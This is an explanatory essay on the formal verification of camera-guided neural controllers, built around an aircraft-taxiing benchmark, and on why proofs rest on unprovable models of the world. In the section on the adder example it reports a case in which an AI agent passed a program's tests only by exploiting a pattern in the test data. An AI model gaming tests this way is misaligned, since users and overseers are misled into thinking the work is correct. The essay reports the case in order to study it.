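# Why proofs about camera-based systems depend on models of the world that cannot be proved

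## What is proved when a camera-based system is verified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs. A proof covers every run that a mathematical description of the system allows, not just the runs somebody thought to test. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to apply formal verification to cars, robots and aircraft that steer by camera. These systems interpret images with a neural network, a function with many numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples.

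*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) reduces verification to three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be proved. The verifier, a program that searches for a proof, then determines whether the system has the property in that environment. The environment model contains everything the proof assumes about the world outside the software. For a printer driver, this can be a short list of the signals the printer may send back, but for a vehicle that steers by camera, it has to include some description of what the camera will see.

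### An aircraft on a runway

The standard small example is based on TaxiNet, a system supplied by Boeing that uses a camera to taxi an aircraft down a runway. In the version that *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes, a camera on the right wing faces forward, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from each image, and a handwritten rule turns the estimate into a steering angle. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer built a much smaller version in a flight simulator, with a Cessna 208B rolling at 5 metres per second. Later verification work adopted their design as a benchmark.

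The aircraft's state consists of the two physical quantities that the proof tracks. The first, p, is the aircraft's distance in metres to the left or right of the centreline. The second, θ, is the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the direction of the runway.

The camera delivers a colour image of 200 by 360 pixels, far more than a verifier can easily handle. So the software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to grey, divides it into 128 square blocks and keeps one number per block, the average of its 16 brightest pixels. This leaves an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels in which the painted lines still stand out. The software then shifts all the values so that they average 0.5, which makes the network less sensitive to changes in lighting. The network takes this image as input and estimates p and θ. Julian and colleagues gave it only 32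 units in its hidden layers, partly so that a verifier could analyse it quickly.

A proportional rule does the steering, which means that the correction grows in proportion to the error. In the version that later papers verify, the steering angle is

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

where the hats mark the network's estimates, p̂ is in metres and both angles are in degrees. Suppose the aircraft is 5 m off the centreline, points straight down the runway, and the estimates are exact. The rule gives −3.7°, a gentle turn back towards the middle. The camera takes one picture per second and the steering stays fixed in between, so a second later the aircraft is about 4.85 m out with its nose 3.7° inwards, and the next correction is only about −2°.

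This repeating cycle, in which the image determines the steering, the steering changes the state and the new state determines the next image, is a closed loop. The whole loop has to be safe, and good behaviour on single images does not prove that it is. Julian and colleagues ran a search program that could alter each pixel by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pushing the steering the same way in every image could not force the aircraft off the taxiway, but pushing it to the right first and then hard to the left could, even though no single image in that sequence was responsible.

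### One step of the loop

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one turn of such a loop as a single equation:

next state = s + (F(s) + B u(h(s, ξ)) + ε) δ

It is easiest to read from the inside out. The letter s is the current state, here the pair (p, θ), and h is the sensor model, a mathematical rule that fixes which images the camera can produce in each state. The sensor model takes two inputs because the state alone does not determine the image. The second input, ξ (the Greek letter xi), stands for light, weather and whatever else alters the image. In the taxiing benchmark, ξ also has to include how far along the runway the aircraft has rolled, because the state omits this distance and the camera sees a different image when it looks at a painted dash of the centreline than when it looks at a gap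 between dashes.

What comes out of h is an image, in this case 128 numbers. The controller u, which is the network and the steering rule taken together, turns the image into a command. B determines which part of the state the command acts on; steering acts on the heading and only through the heading on the position. F(s) is the rate at which the state would change with no command at all, since an aircraft whose nose points off the line drifts sideways by itself. The term ε is a disturbance, a gust of wind for instance, which the benchmark sets to zero. Everything inside the large bracket is a rate of change, and multiplying by δ, the length of the time step, turns it into a change. With a step of 0.05 seconds and a distance of 5 m between the front and back wheels, the equation becomes

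next p = p + 0.25 sin θ

next θ = θ + 0.05 tan φ

with the second line in radians. The camera has disappeared from view here, but it is still inside φ, because φ depends on the estimates and the estimates depend on the image.

The model specifies a set of allowed values for ξ and another for ε, without assigning probabilities to them. The equation therefore yields a set of possible next states, one for each combination of values. A proof must hold even if ξ takes its worst allowed value at every step, and it does not cover values outside the set.

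*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) shows how much depends on h and ξ. It uses the same type of aircraft, the same steering coefficients and a larger network that reads full colour images. It estimates from simulator pictures which starting states lead off the runway, once with perfect knowledge of the state and once with the camera. The camera added unsafe starting states, mostly near the edges. When the aircraft started about 110 m along the runway in the morning, the network's estimate followed a marking at the side instead of the centreline, and the aircraft rolled off. This did not happen when the marking was masked in the image, or at night, when the marking was too dark to register. From 190 m along, some starts that were safe in the morning failed at night because the centreline was too faint. The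 aircraft's dynamics and the steering rule were the same in all these cases.

In the equation, only u stands for software that an engineer can read. The sensor model h, the allowed range of ξ, the motion described by F and B, and the bound on ε all belong to the environment model.

### Proving that it stays there

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens. In the benchmark, the aircraft must never leave the runway, whose edges lie 10 m either side of the centreline, so the property is that the magnitude of p never exceeds 10. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was much stricter, to track the centreline to within 1.5 m, and proving that the aircraft stays on the runway does not prove that it meets this requirement.

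The property also needs a set of starting states, because an aircraft that starts at the edge of the runway, pointing 10° outwards, will be off it a twentieth of a second later whatever the software does.

In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe the general task as checking whether a system will reach a given set of unsafe states, given a model and a set of initial states. The reachable set at step k contains every state the model allows after k steps, from any permitted start and under any permitted sequence of ξ and ε. If none of these sets contains a state with p beyond 10 m, the property holds. Simulation cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many starting states and it can test only some of them. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulated taxi runs under four kinds of cloud, and after 20 seconds the aircraft was never much more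 than a metre from the centreline. This is encouraging, but it covers only 400 starting states.

The exact reachable set usually has a curved shape that no program can compute. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every state reachable in the model and possibly others. Suppose the aircraft starts in the box of states with p between 5.0 and 5.2 m and θ between 0° and 0.5°, and every image the model allows for those states leads to a steering angle between −4.5° and −3.5°. Putting the extremes into the two equations above gives a new box one step later, with p between 5.000 and 5.203 m and θ between −0.23° and 0.33°. The new box contains every state the aircraft can reach from the old one. It also contains some states the aircraft cannot reach, because the calculation pairs the largest heading error with the weakest correction, whereas the steering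 rule corrects larger errors more strongly.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for the whole benchmark. They divided the states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each about 17 cm wide and half a degree tall. For each cell their procedure goes as follows:

1. A program that can bound a network's output over a whole range of inputs finds the smallest and largest steering angle possible anywhere in the cell.
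2. The extremes of position, heading and steering go through the equations of motion, which gives a rectangle of possible next states.
3. Every cell that the rectangle touches counts as a possible successor.

Repeating the procedure from the initial cells gives an over-approximation of the reachable set at each step. If the collection of cells stops changing, that over-approximation holds at all later times. For starts across the width of the runway with headings within 10°, Katz and colleagues found that the set shrank and, after 16 seconds, settled in a small region around the centreline.

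To find out which starting states are safe, they ran the same successor table backwards. They marked every cell beyond 10 m, then kept marking cells that had a marked successor until there were no more to mark. The unmarked cells are safe, and included every position on the runway, provided the heading error was reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway were near the edges, with the nose pointing outwards.

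If the over-approximation avoids the unsafe states at every step, so does the smaller set inside it. If the over-approximation touches the unsafe region, the aircraft may be in danger or the calculation may have been too loose, so the verifier returns "inconclusive".

The overestimate can be large, because each step starts from the overestimated result of the step before. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, followed a single cell of the taxiing grid. With the method of Katz and colleagues, it spread to 18 cells after one control step and 55 after two. Tracking which steering angle goes with which state, and treating two steps as one calculation, reduced the 55 cells to 25. The aircraft, the network and the assumptions about images were the same each time, so the other 30 cells came only from the imprecision of the first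 method.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) reports that a cell-by-cell method verified 90% of the benchmark's states as safe with one image per second, 76% with ten and none with a hundred. A controller that looks at the runway more often would normally steer better. The figure fell to zero because the method rounds the aircraft's position outwards to whole cells of 17 cm a hundred times a second, although the aircraft moves only millimetres sideways between images.

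### When the controller sees only an image

The worked example used an assumed range of steering angles for all the images the camera could deliver from inside the box. How that range is obtained depends on the kind of sensor the system has.

Most of the verification literature covers systems without cameras. The controller reads the state directly, so h(s, ξ) = s. The term u(h(s, ξ)) becomes u(s), and every remaining term is a formula. Finding the range of u over a box of states is then a well-posed mathematical problem, though it may be hard. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports how such methods currently perform on 12 benchmark problems from a 2025 competition. Its tool certified six of the eight systems that meet their requirements and computed reachable sets for all four that do not. The main limits are computing time and loose bounds, which better algorithms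 can reduce.

With a camera, nobody can write down a formula for h that takes a position, a heading and the weather and returns the picture. Katz and colleagues point out that specifying the possible inputs directly would require defining all the arrays of pixels that look like a runway. Allowing every array would avoid that task, but at 256 shades of grey per pixel there are 2 to the power 1,024 of them, a number with 309 digits, and nearly all are meaningless noise. The steering range would then include whatever the network outputs on noise, the boxes would grow, and the proof would most likely fail at once. Seshia and colleagues similarly expect over-generous models of city traffic to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

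The proof therefore needs a replacement for h that is narrower than "any image at all" but still simple enough to calculate with. Katz and colleagues used an image surrogate, a computable stand-in for the camera. Their surrogate is a second neural network, trained on 10,000 simulator pictures, which generates a runway image from p, θ and two further numbers that replace ξ. Feeding the generator's output into the controller gives one function of four numbers, and the methods for state-reading controllers apply to it.

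The verification shows that the size of p stays at or below 10 m from every verified starting cell, for all values of the two extra numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 at every step. This result does not refer to the real camera, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only with respect to the images the generator can produce. Applying the result to an aircraft on a runway requires assuming that the images the real camera delivers in each state are among those the model allows, and that the real aircraft moves as the equations describe.

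Other substitutes for h lead to other premises, but every result of this kind has the form "if the environment model is right, then the property holds." *Trustworthy AI* (2020) includes the environment in the statement of a verification task to make the assumptions explicit.

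## Why the match between model and world cannot itself be proved

The proof about the taxiing aircraft applies to a real runway only if its environment model is right. No second proof can establish that the model is right, even with better mathematics or faster computers.

Write M for the model, W for the real aircraft in its real surroundings, and R for the requirement, here that the aircraft stays on the runway. A behaviour is a sequence of states, one for each turn of the loop. The argument then runs as follows:

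1. A proof establishes that every behaviour M allows satisfies R.
2. To conclude that the real aircraft satisfies R, one needs a further premise: every behaviour of W is among the behaviours M allows. This is the containment condition.
3. The containment condition concerns what M may have left out. A derivation inside M uses only M's assumptions, so it comes out the same whether or not something is missing from them. It therefore cannot establish the condition.
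4. An engineer can write a richer model, M′, which includes things M omitted, and prove that M allows every behaviour M′ allows. This is a genuine theorem, but it relates two models. To reach W, one now needs every behaviour of W to be among those of M′, and the third step applies to M′ just as it did to M.
5. However long the chain of models, its last link joins a model to the world, and only observation bears on that link.

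Suppose two airports are alike in everything M covers. At the first, the containment condition is true, because every image from the wing camera leads to a steering angle that M allows. At the second, a contractor has left a long strip of white tape on the tarmac, and the network follows it at an angle that M does not allow. The engineers have the same M, the same network and the same proof at both airports. They therefore cannot derive the containment condition from M, because the same derivation would be valid at the second airport, where the condition is false.

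Containment is enough for the proof to apply to the real aircraft, but the aircraft may stay safe without it. In the worked example of the box of states, M allowed a heading error of at most 0.33° after one step. If a patch of glare made the network steer 2° outwards instead of inwards, an aircraft with a heading error of 0.5° would end the step at 0.6°, which is outside what M allows. But it would still be almost 5 m from the edge, and ordinary images over the next few seconds would bring it back. When containment fails, the proof no longer applies, and safety depends on luck or spare margin.

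The regress in the fourth step already appears in the taxiing work of Katz and colleagues. Their image surrogate was trained on pictures from a flight simulator, and comparing the two is worthwhile. But the simulator is also a model, with its own paint, clouds and rules for how light falls on concrete. Even if the surrogate matched it perfectly, whether the simulator matches the world would remain an open question.

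### The moon and the missing theory

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

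Brian Cantwell Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) with this story. He wrote the paper for a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war, and argued that a correctness proof for the warning system would not have prevented the false alarm.

Smith pictures a computer on the left, the world on the right, and a model of the world between them. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but Smith held that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world. The designers' model of the sky left out echoes from the moon, so a program could have handled every echo exactly as the model required and still have raised the alarm. Smith saw no reason to think that writing a formal specification would have made anyone think of the moon.

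Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because a proof compares two formal descriptions, the program and its specification. In his example, a program has to split a number C into two factors, and the specification is A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. This answer is useless even though the proof is valid, because whoever wrote the specification forgot to exclude 1. Smith grants that people often notice such mistakes while attempting a proof, because they have to spell out their model.

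Smith gives a smaller example that is closer to cameras. Some traffic lights detect vehicles with metal detectors under the road, and bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger them. The software may respond perfectly to every vehicle the detector registers, but the sensor model wrongly assumes that every vehicle contains enough iron.

Smith also pointed out that a simulation is built from a model, so it tests only how the program relates to that model. On this view, neither the 400 simulated taxi runs by Julian and colleagues nor the proof by Katz and colleagues could reveal a feature of real runways that the simulator lacks.

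His remark that no theory covers the relation between model and world is too strong if he means science in general, because experimenters have well-developed methods for estimating how far off a model's predictions are. But those methods yield estimates with error bars, so his conclusion about proofs still holds.

### The quarrel over certainty

Three years later, *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (Fetzer, 1988) caused an uproar with a similar argument. The philosopher James Fetzer distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, and deductive proof applies to it. A program, as Fetzer used the word, makes a physical machine do things, and we can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

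Fetzer raised a problem similar to Smith's, but about the computer instead of the moon. In Fetzer's version, W is the physical processor and M is the abstract machine the programmer has in mind. The inference from M to W fails at the same step as in Smith's.

Ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said he had attacked a straw man, because published work on verification contained no promise of an absolute guarantee about programs on real hardware. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, had promised exactly that. He also denied having called verification useless, and said that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance. Neither side thought that a proof could guarantee what a physical machine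 does, so they were disagreeing about whether anyone had claimed it could.

Part of the dispute was about one sentence by Hoare. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise's 1989 review of the dispute for mathematicians, reported Hoare as writing that one can in principle find out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone. A reader, Richard Dudley of MIT, pointed out that Barwise had left out four of Hoare's words, "in any given environment". With those words restored, Hoare's claim seems much more modest.

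Barwise replied that they settled nothing, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings of the program or a mathematical description of them. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer's objection applies. If he meant the description, the proof is possible, but its usefulness depends on how well the description fits the surroundings. Barwise called overlooking this difference the "Fallacy of Identification" and thought people on both sides had committed it.

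Fetzer overstated his case in one respect. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) observed that some specifications are true whatever the machine does. An example is "The aircraft leaves the runway or it does not", which needs no containment condition. However, no useful safety requirement is like this.

### Writing the assumption down

Engineers cannot prove the premise about the world, but they can at least state it. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), a draft reply to Fetzer, shows where the premise is needed, using the example of a program that clears aircraft to land. Whether the program sends the right message for each combination of requests and sensor readings is a purely mathematical question. Whether the aircraft land safely also depends on sensors that locate them correctly, working radio links, obedient pilots, and the absence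 of aircraft that are not using the system. McCarthy held that safe landing becomes a mathematical question only once somebody supplies a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft, and that the answer then holds within that theory.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson made the division general in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). A requirement, as Jackson (1997) explains in *The meaning of requirements*, is a condition on the environment and not on the machine. Their scheme, which Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula", is

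K, S ⊢ R

where K is domain knowledge, S is the specification of the software, R is the requirement, and the symbol ⊢ means that what stands on its right follows logically from what stands on its left. For the taxiing aircraft, R is that p stays within 10 m. S is a rule that assigns a steering angle to every array of 128 grey values. K is everything else: which images the camera delivers in which state, and how the aircraft moves. S mentions only pixels and angles and R mentions only position, so without K nothing connects them. A proof establishes that R follows from K and S, but it does nothing to show that K is true.

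Even the symbols in K depend on ordinary language to connect them to the world. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on Zave and Jackson's paper, defines a "designation" as an informal description of what a formal term refers to. Somebody has to say that p is the distance from the painted centreline to a particular point on the aircraft. If the people who measure p on the runway use a different point, the proof is still valid, but it is about the wrong quantity.

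Parnas and Madey (1995) divide K further, in a scheme known as the four-variable model. Its variables are the quantities in the world that the system monitors, the quantities it controls, the inputs the software receives and the outputs it produces. Four relations connect them:

| Relation | What it describes | In the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| NAT | what nature allows | how position and heading respond to the wheels |
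| REQ | what the system ought to achieve | the aircraft stays on the runway |
| IN | how the sensors turn monitored quantities into inputs | which images can arise at each position and heading |
| OUT | how the outputs affect controlled quantities | how the wheels follow the steering command |

The software is acceptable if REQ holds whenever NAT, IN and OUT hold and the software behaves as its own description requires. The sensor has its own relation, IN, which is not a function because one state can produce many readings. For an altimeter, IN may take one line, such as "the reading is within 10 m of the true height". For a camera, IN is the sensor model h together with all the permitted values of ξ, and the scheme gives no guidance on how to write it.

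A recent example with a simpler sensing system shows what happens when IN is wrong. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a small drone that must follow the walls of an apartment at a safe distance of 200 mm. The developers assumed that its distance estimate was accurate enough. In flight, the localisation system reported 210 mm when the wall was 190 mm away, so the controller carried on and the drone repeatedly hit the wall. The developers found no fault in the implementation. By its own estimate, the drone had kept its distance throughout, so a proof that assumed the estimate was correct would have been valid.

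### An adder with no model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument for a time when AI agents write software and tests faster than people can check them. Krentsel and colleagues define the model gap as the difference between the environment model and the real world. This gap matters when the model omits or misrepresents something that decides whether the software does its job. They distinguish it from the requirement gap, which is the difference between what people wrote down and what they wanted. Smith's factoring program went wrong because of a requirement gap. A proof can't close either of these gaps, but it can close the evaluation gap, which exists when tests miss a failure that the model allows.

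In one of their cases, an AI agent had to speed up a program for storing data. It achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test, but only because the test data followed a predictable pattern, which let the agent's program regenerate the values on request instead of storing them. Real users store arbitrary values. One could even have proved that the program returns the right answers under a model in which all data follow the pattern.

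Krentsel and colleagues examine two ways of avoiding the regress. The first is to test in the real world instead of using a model. But there are too many relevant conditions to test them all, and some are too slow, expensive or dangerous to test. Others do not exist yet. For example, a program that runs well today may fail after an update leaves it with less memory. The second way is to write a complete formal specification of the real world and prove that the requirement holds under it. But that specification is also a model, and adding detail to it does not establish that it includes everything important.

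They limit their claim to open and changing systems, and give an 8-bit adder as a case where the gap between model and world can be closed. For every pair of 8-bit numbers x and y, the adder must output (x + y) mod 256, so the count restarts from zero after 255. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs, so a model can include them all. Given the fixed rules of Boolean logic, the model leaves out nothing relevant to this requirement. The result does not cover timing, power consumption, heat tolerance or behaviour under faults, and each would need a larger model that might have its own gap.

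The example is right, but the gap closes only because Krentsel and colleagues fix the Boolean rules in advance, which makes the adder's "world" itself a mathematical object. Whether a particular chip follows those rules is Fetzer's question again. An engineer could test the chip on all 65,536 pairs, which would give excellent evidence but not proof, because the same pair might give a different answer next year or at 90°C. With the taxiing camera, an engineer could not test every possible image even once.

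### A different limit: undecidability

Several recent papers prove that AI verification has limits of another kind. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who can study a program's code for as long as he likes, with the rules and surroundings fixed. If he approves programs only on checkable evidence, he cannot approve every program that never performs a forbidden action without also approving some that do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reach a related result about arbitrary AI models, but add that provably aligned systems can be built from proven parts. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue from theorems in the tradition of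 Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some truths unproved.

All these results limit what anyone can prove inside a model. Pérez-Acle describes the obstacle as "computational, not informational", meaning that the gatekeeper has all the facts but cannot draw every conclusion from them. With the containment condition, the facts themselves are missing. An oracle that answered every mathematical question would remove Pérez-Acle's obstacle but would provide no information about the tape on the tarmac. Conversely, the taxiing benchmark has a finite grid of cells, and its verifier finished and returned an answer, but that answer did not settle whether the containment condition held.

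### What follows and what does not

The argument about models shows only that nobody can prove that the model matches the world. People have also concluded from it that nobody can have evidence for the match and that a proof which relies on the match is worthless, but neither conclusion follows.

The containment condition covers every run of the real system, including future ones. A single run that violates the condition refutes it, provided that somebody has measured the true state independently, as the drone's reading of 210 mm refuted the assumption about its estimate. No number of runs that satisfy the condition can prove it, because the next run may violate it. In a reply to Fetzer that Barwise quotes, John Dobson and Brian Randell said that the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly can "never be proven, only falsified".

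A claim can be well supported without being proved, though. Suppose engineers compare 3,000 real images, drawn at random from the conditions the aircraft will meet, with what the model allows, and find no violations. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 image in 1,000 violates the model. This is real evidence, but not much for a controller that takes 20 images a second, since a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one violation every 50 seconds. It also depends on the images being a random sample of those conditions, which is another claim about the world.

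A tested explanation supports a prediction better than repetition alone. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that we expect the sun to rise tomorrow because we have a theory of the solar system that also predicts eclipses, as well as because it has always risen. The theory could still fail, and Paulson accepts that no model can be shown to be right, but few people would call their belief in tomorrow's sunrise unsupported.

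The proof is useful because it narrows what engineers must check. If every behaviour in M satisfies R, a real run can violate R only by leaving M. So if 999 taxi runs in 1,000 stay within the model, at least 999 in 1,000 satisfy the requirement. Without the proof, an engineer would also have to worry about software errors in runs that stay within the model.

Paulson's example of this division of labour is seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions. Its developers still test the parts of the code that the proof assumes are correct, the configurations it does not cover, and the timing. Paulson thinks the available evidence suggests that bugs do not turn up in verified code. He concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against people who want to abandon testing altogether, which seems fair.

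Engineers can also measure and repair an assumption that is stated explicitly. As Di Placido and colleagues explain, the drone's developers can replace the assumption that "the estimate is accurate" with a range of possible errors and keep the drone farther from the wall. But if the model fits badly, the bound on unsafe runs is so weak that the proof is of little use.

### Why cameras are a hard case

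Fetzer's critics reasonably objected that all this is true of applied mathematics in general. Engineers calculate the loads on bridges without a proof that steel will behave tomorrow as it did today, and nobody concludes that structural engineering is mistaken. Bevier, Smith and Young made the same point about logic gates in a letter that Barwise discusses. A physical gate does not always behave like the Boolean function it represents, but they thought the difference small enough to make Fetzer's objections inconsequential.

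The objection is right, and nothing in the five steps is specific to cameras. But engineers can find more support for the containment condition in some cases than in others. A logic gate's input is a voltage, a well-tested theory covers the circuit, and the conditions that theory needs fit on a data sheet. A range sensor's input is a distance, and engineers can measure the error against a ruler. A camera's input is everything in front of the lens, including paint, tyre marks, puddles, shadows, other aircraft and perhaps a strip of tape.

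A graphics program can calculate a very accurate picture from a complete description of the surfaces and the light. But there is no accepted theory of which scenes can occur, so there is no list of the images the camera can produce.

Rearranging the description in the four-variable model does not help, because it only moves the missing knowledge from the relation IN to the relation NAT. If the monitored quantities are only p and θ, IN has to link each pair of values to every picture that any scene could produce there. If engineers also count the scene as a monitored quantity, IN only has to describe the optics, but NAT then has to specify which scenes can occur.

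Cameras also weaken the usual defence of approximate models. Barwise argued that if the world is "continuous enough" and the assumptions are close to the truth, the conclusions will be too. For example, a bridge that carries 1% more weight than planned sags about 1% more. Small differences can have much larger effects on a network that reads images. Chakraborty and Bansal found that a single marking at the side of the runway determined whether an aircraft tracked the centreline or rolled off. Paulson illustrates this weakness in computer systems generally with a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Good results on one set of scenes are therefore weaker evidence about a slightly different set than an engineer used to bridges would expect.

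The difficulty varies from one setting to another. Smith thought modelling had its best chance in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", where people have clearly defined the relevant objects and their properties in advance. Smith counted the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport among the relatively systematic ones. A runway has standard markings and restricted access, so its scenes vary less than those on a city street. Engineers can also widen a model to cover more of what happens. Even so, no theory provides the rule that leads from states to images, so researchers have had to construct it from either the geometry of the scene or recorded pictures.

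## Stand-ins for the camera: geometric and learned image models

Engineers can calculate a camera's image if they know which shapes are in front of it. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft that lands by camera. The scene contains only the two long edges of a runway, which are 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. The camera is an ideal pinhole, in which light travels in straight lines through a single point, without lens blur or distortion. A pixel is 1 if a runway edge crosses it and 0 if not.

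### Calculating the picture from geometry

A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears at a distance f X/Z from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a point on the runway's edge 20 m to the side appears 10 pixels from the centre when it is 1,000 m ahead and 20 pixels when it is 500 m ahead. The aircraft's position and pitch determine X and Z for every point on the runway's edges, and so the whole image.

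The division by Z is awkward for a verifier. Many verifiers need networks of rectified linear units, each of which passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces, and X/Z is curved. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore changed the coordinates. They replaced position and pitch with the places where the two ends of a runway edge appear in the image, (a, b) and (c, d), and added a fifth number, e = ad − bc. A point (x, y) in the image lies on the line through those two ends exactly when

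(b − d) x + (c − a) y + e = 0

For a given pixel corner, x and y are constants, so the left-hand side is a weighted sum of five numbers, which a network can easily compute. This sum is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other, so if it is positive at one corner of a pixel and negative at another, the line crosses that pixel. This let Santa Cruz and Shoukry write the camera as a neural network whose weights they chose by hand.

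They then connected this network's output to the controller's input. The combined network takes the state as input and outputs a command, with the image as an intermediate layer. To verify a landing, they divide the states into small regions, use the equations of motion to calculate which commands are acceptable in each region, and use a verifier to check that the combined network issues only those commands there.

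The guarantee covers exactly one image per state. The model contains only two lines, so anyone can see that it leaves out everything else, including centreline markings, shadows, rain, other aircraft and strips of tape. This is the approach's great merit. Santa Cruz and Shoukry preferred geometry because other researchers had tested their abstractions of perception only on samples. But their own proof is about an ideal pinhole camera above an otherwise empty plain, and whether a real camera resembles it still has to be checked by observation. An aircraft would also need other software to reduce real photographs to black-and-white edges, and the proof does not cover that software.

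### Learning to draw the runway

Two lines cannot represent most scenes, so Katz and colleagues trained a network to generate runway images instead. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs two networks. The generator receives the aircraft's state and some random numbers and outputs an image. The discriminator receives an image and a state and estimates the probability that the image came from the training set. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish training images from generated ones, and adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as training images.

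The random numbers, known as latent inputs, represent what the state leaves out, such as whether a painted dash or a gap is in the camera's view. Nobody specifies what each latent input should represent. Training determines how they affect the generator's output, in whatever way makes that output more like the training pictures.

The first generator that Katz and colleagues trained was too complicated for their verifier, so they tried two ways of training a smaller one with four layers of 256 units. When they trained it against the discriminator, its images showed only the gaps between dashes. This is a common failure called mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a narrow range of images that fool the discriminator. When they trained the small network to copy the large generator's images, it produced both dashes and gaps, and they kept this version. A proof about the collapsed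 generator would have been just as valid, but it would not have covered what the aircraft does when a dash is in view.

They also found that the generator produced artefacts when its latent inputs were near the ends of their range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the possible combinations of the two inputs. They then joined the generator to the controller and ran their cell-by-cell procedure.

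Because the latent inputs may change at every step, the model includes runs in which dashes appear and disappear at random. These extra behaviours do not undermine the guarantee, but missing ones would. All 10,000 training pictures came from a 200 m stretch of one runway in the flight simulator X-Plane, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. Their guarantee does not cover the darkness in which Chakraborty and Bansal's simulated aircraft lost the centreline.

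### Measuring what the generator can draw

Katz and colleagues also devised a way to measure the range of images the generator can produce. For each training picture, they searched the whole latent range for the most similar image the generator can produce in the same state. They measured similarity by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. A generator's recall at a given distance is the fraction of training pictures with a generated image at least that close.

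The generator they kept had clearly better recall than the collapsed one. Its worst miss was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line, in a state near the limit of the grid. In its worst miss, the collapsed generator left out large parts of a centreline dash.

This measure is sensible because it uses the best match found instead of one arbitrary image, and it gives the whole distribution of distances, including the bad cases. But it falls short of the containment condition, because a small distance in pixels does not ensure a small difference in steering. Julian and colleagues steered the simulated aircraft off the taxiway with changes to each image that had a Euclidean distance of at most 0.4, less than half the distance produced by flipping a single pixel.

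The measure also relies on the training pictures being representative of what the camera will capture. If none of them shows tape on the tarmac, a generator's inability to produce images of tape does not lower its recall.

### One picture per state

Latent inputs make verification harder, so Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed them in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. They argue that nobody can choose a sensible range for an input with no physical meaning, and that a wide range makes the reachable sets grow very large. Their surrogate network takes only the state and generates a single greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels.

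They trained it to keep two errors small. One is the pixel difference between the generated image and the true one, with extra weight on dark pixels because the objects that matter in their scenes are dark. The other is the difference between the commands the controller issues for the two images. Penalizing the second error is a good idea because a generated image can look wrong in many ways without affecting safety, as long as the controller reacts to both images the same way.

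The verification method represents a set of states as a centre point plus a weighted combination of directions, with linear limits on the weights. Layers that only add and multiply by constants transform such a set exactly, but for other layers the method computes a slightly larger set that encloses the true result. The set passes through the surrogate, then the controller, then the equations of motion, and the cycle repeats for 20 steps.

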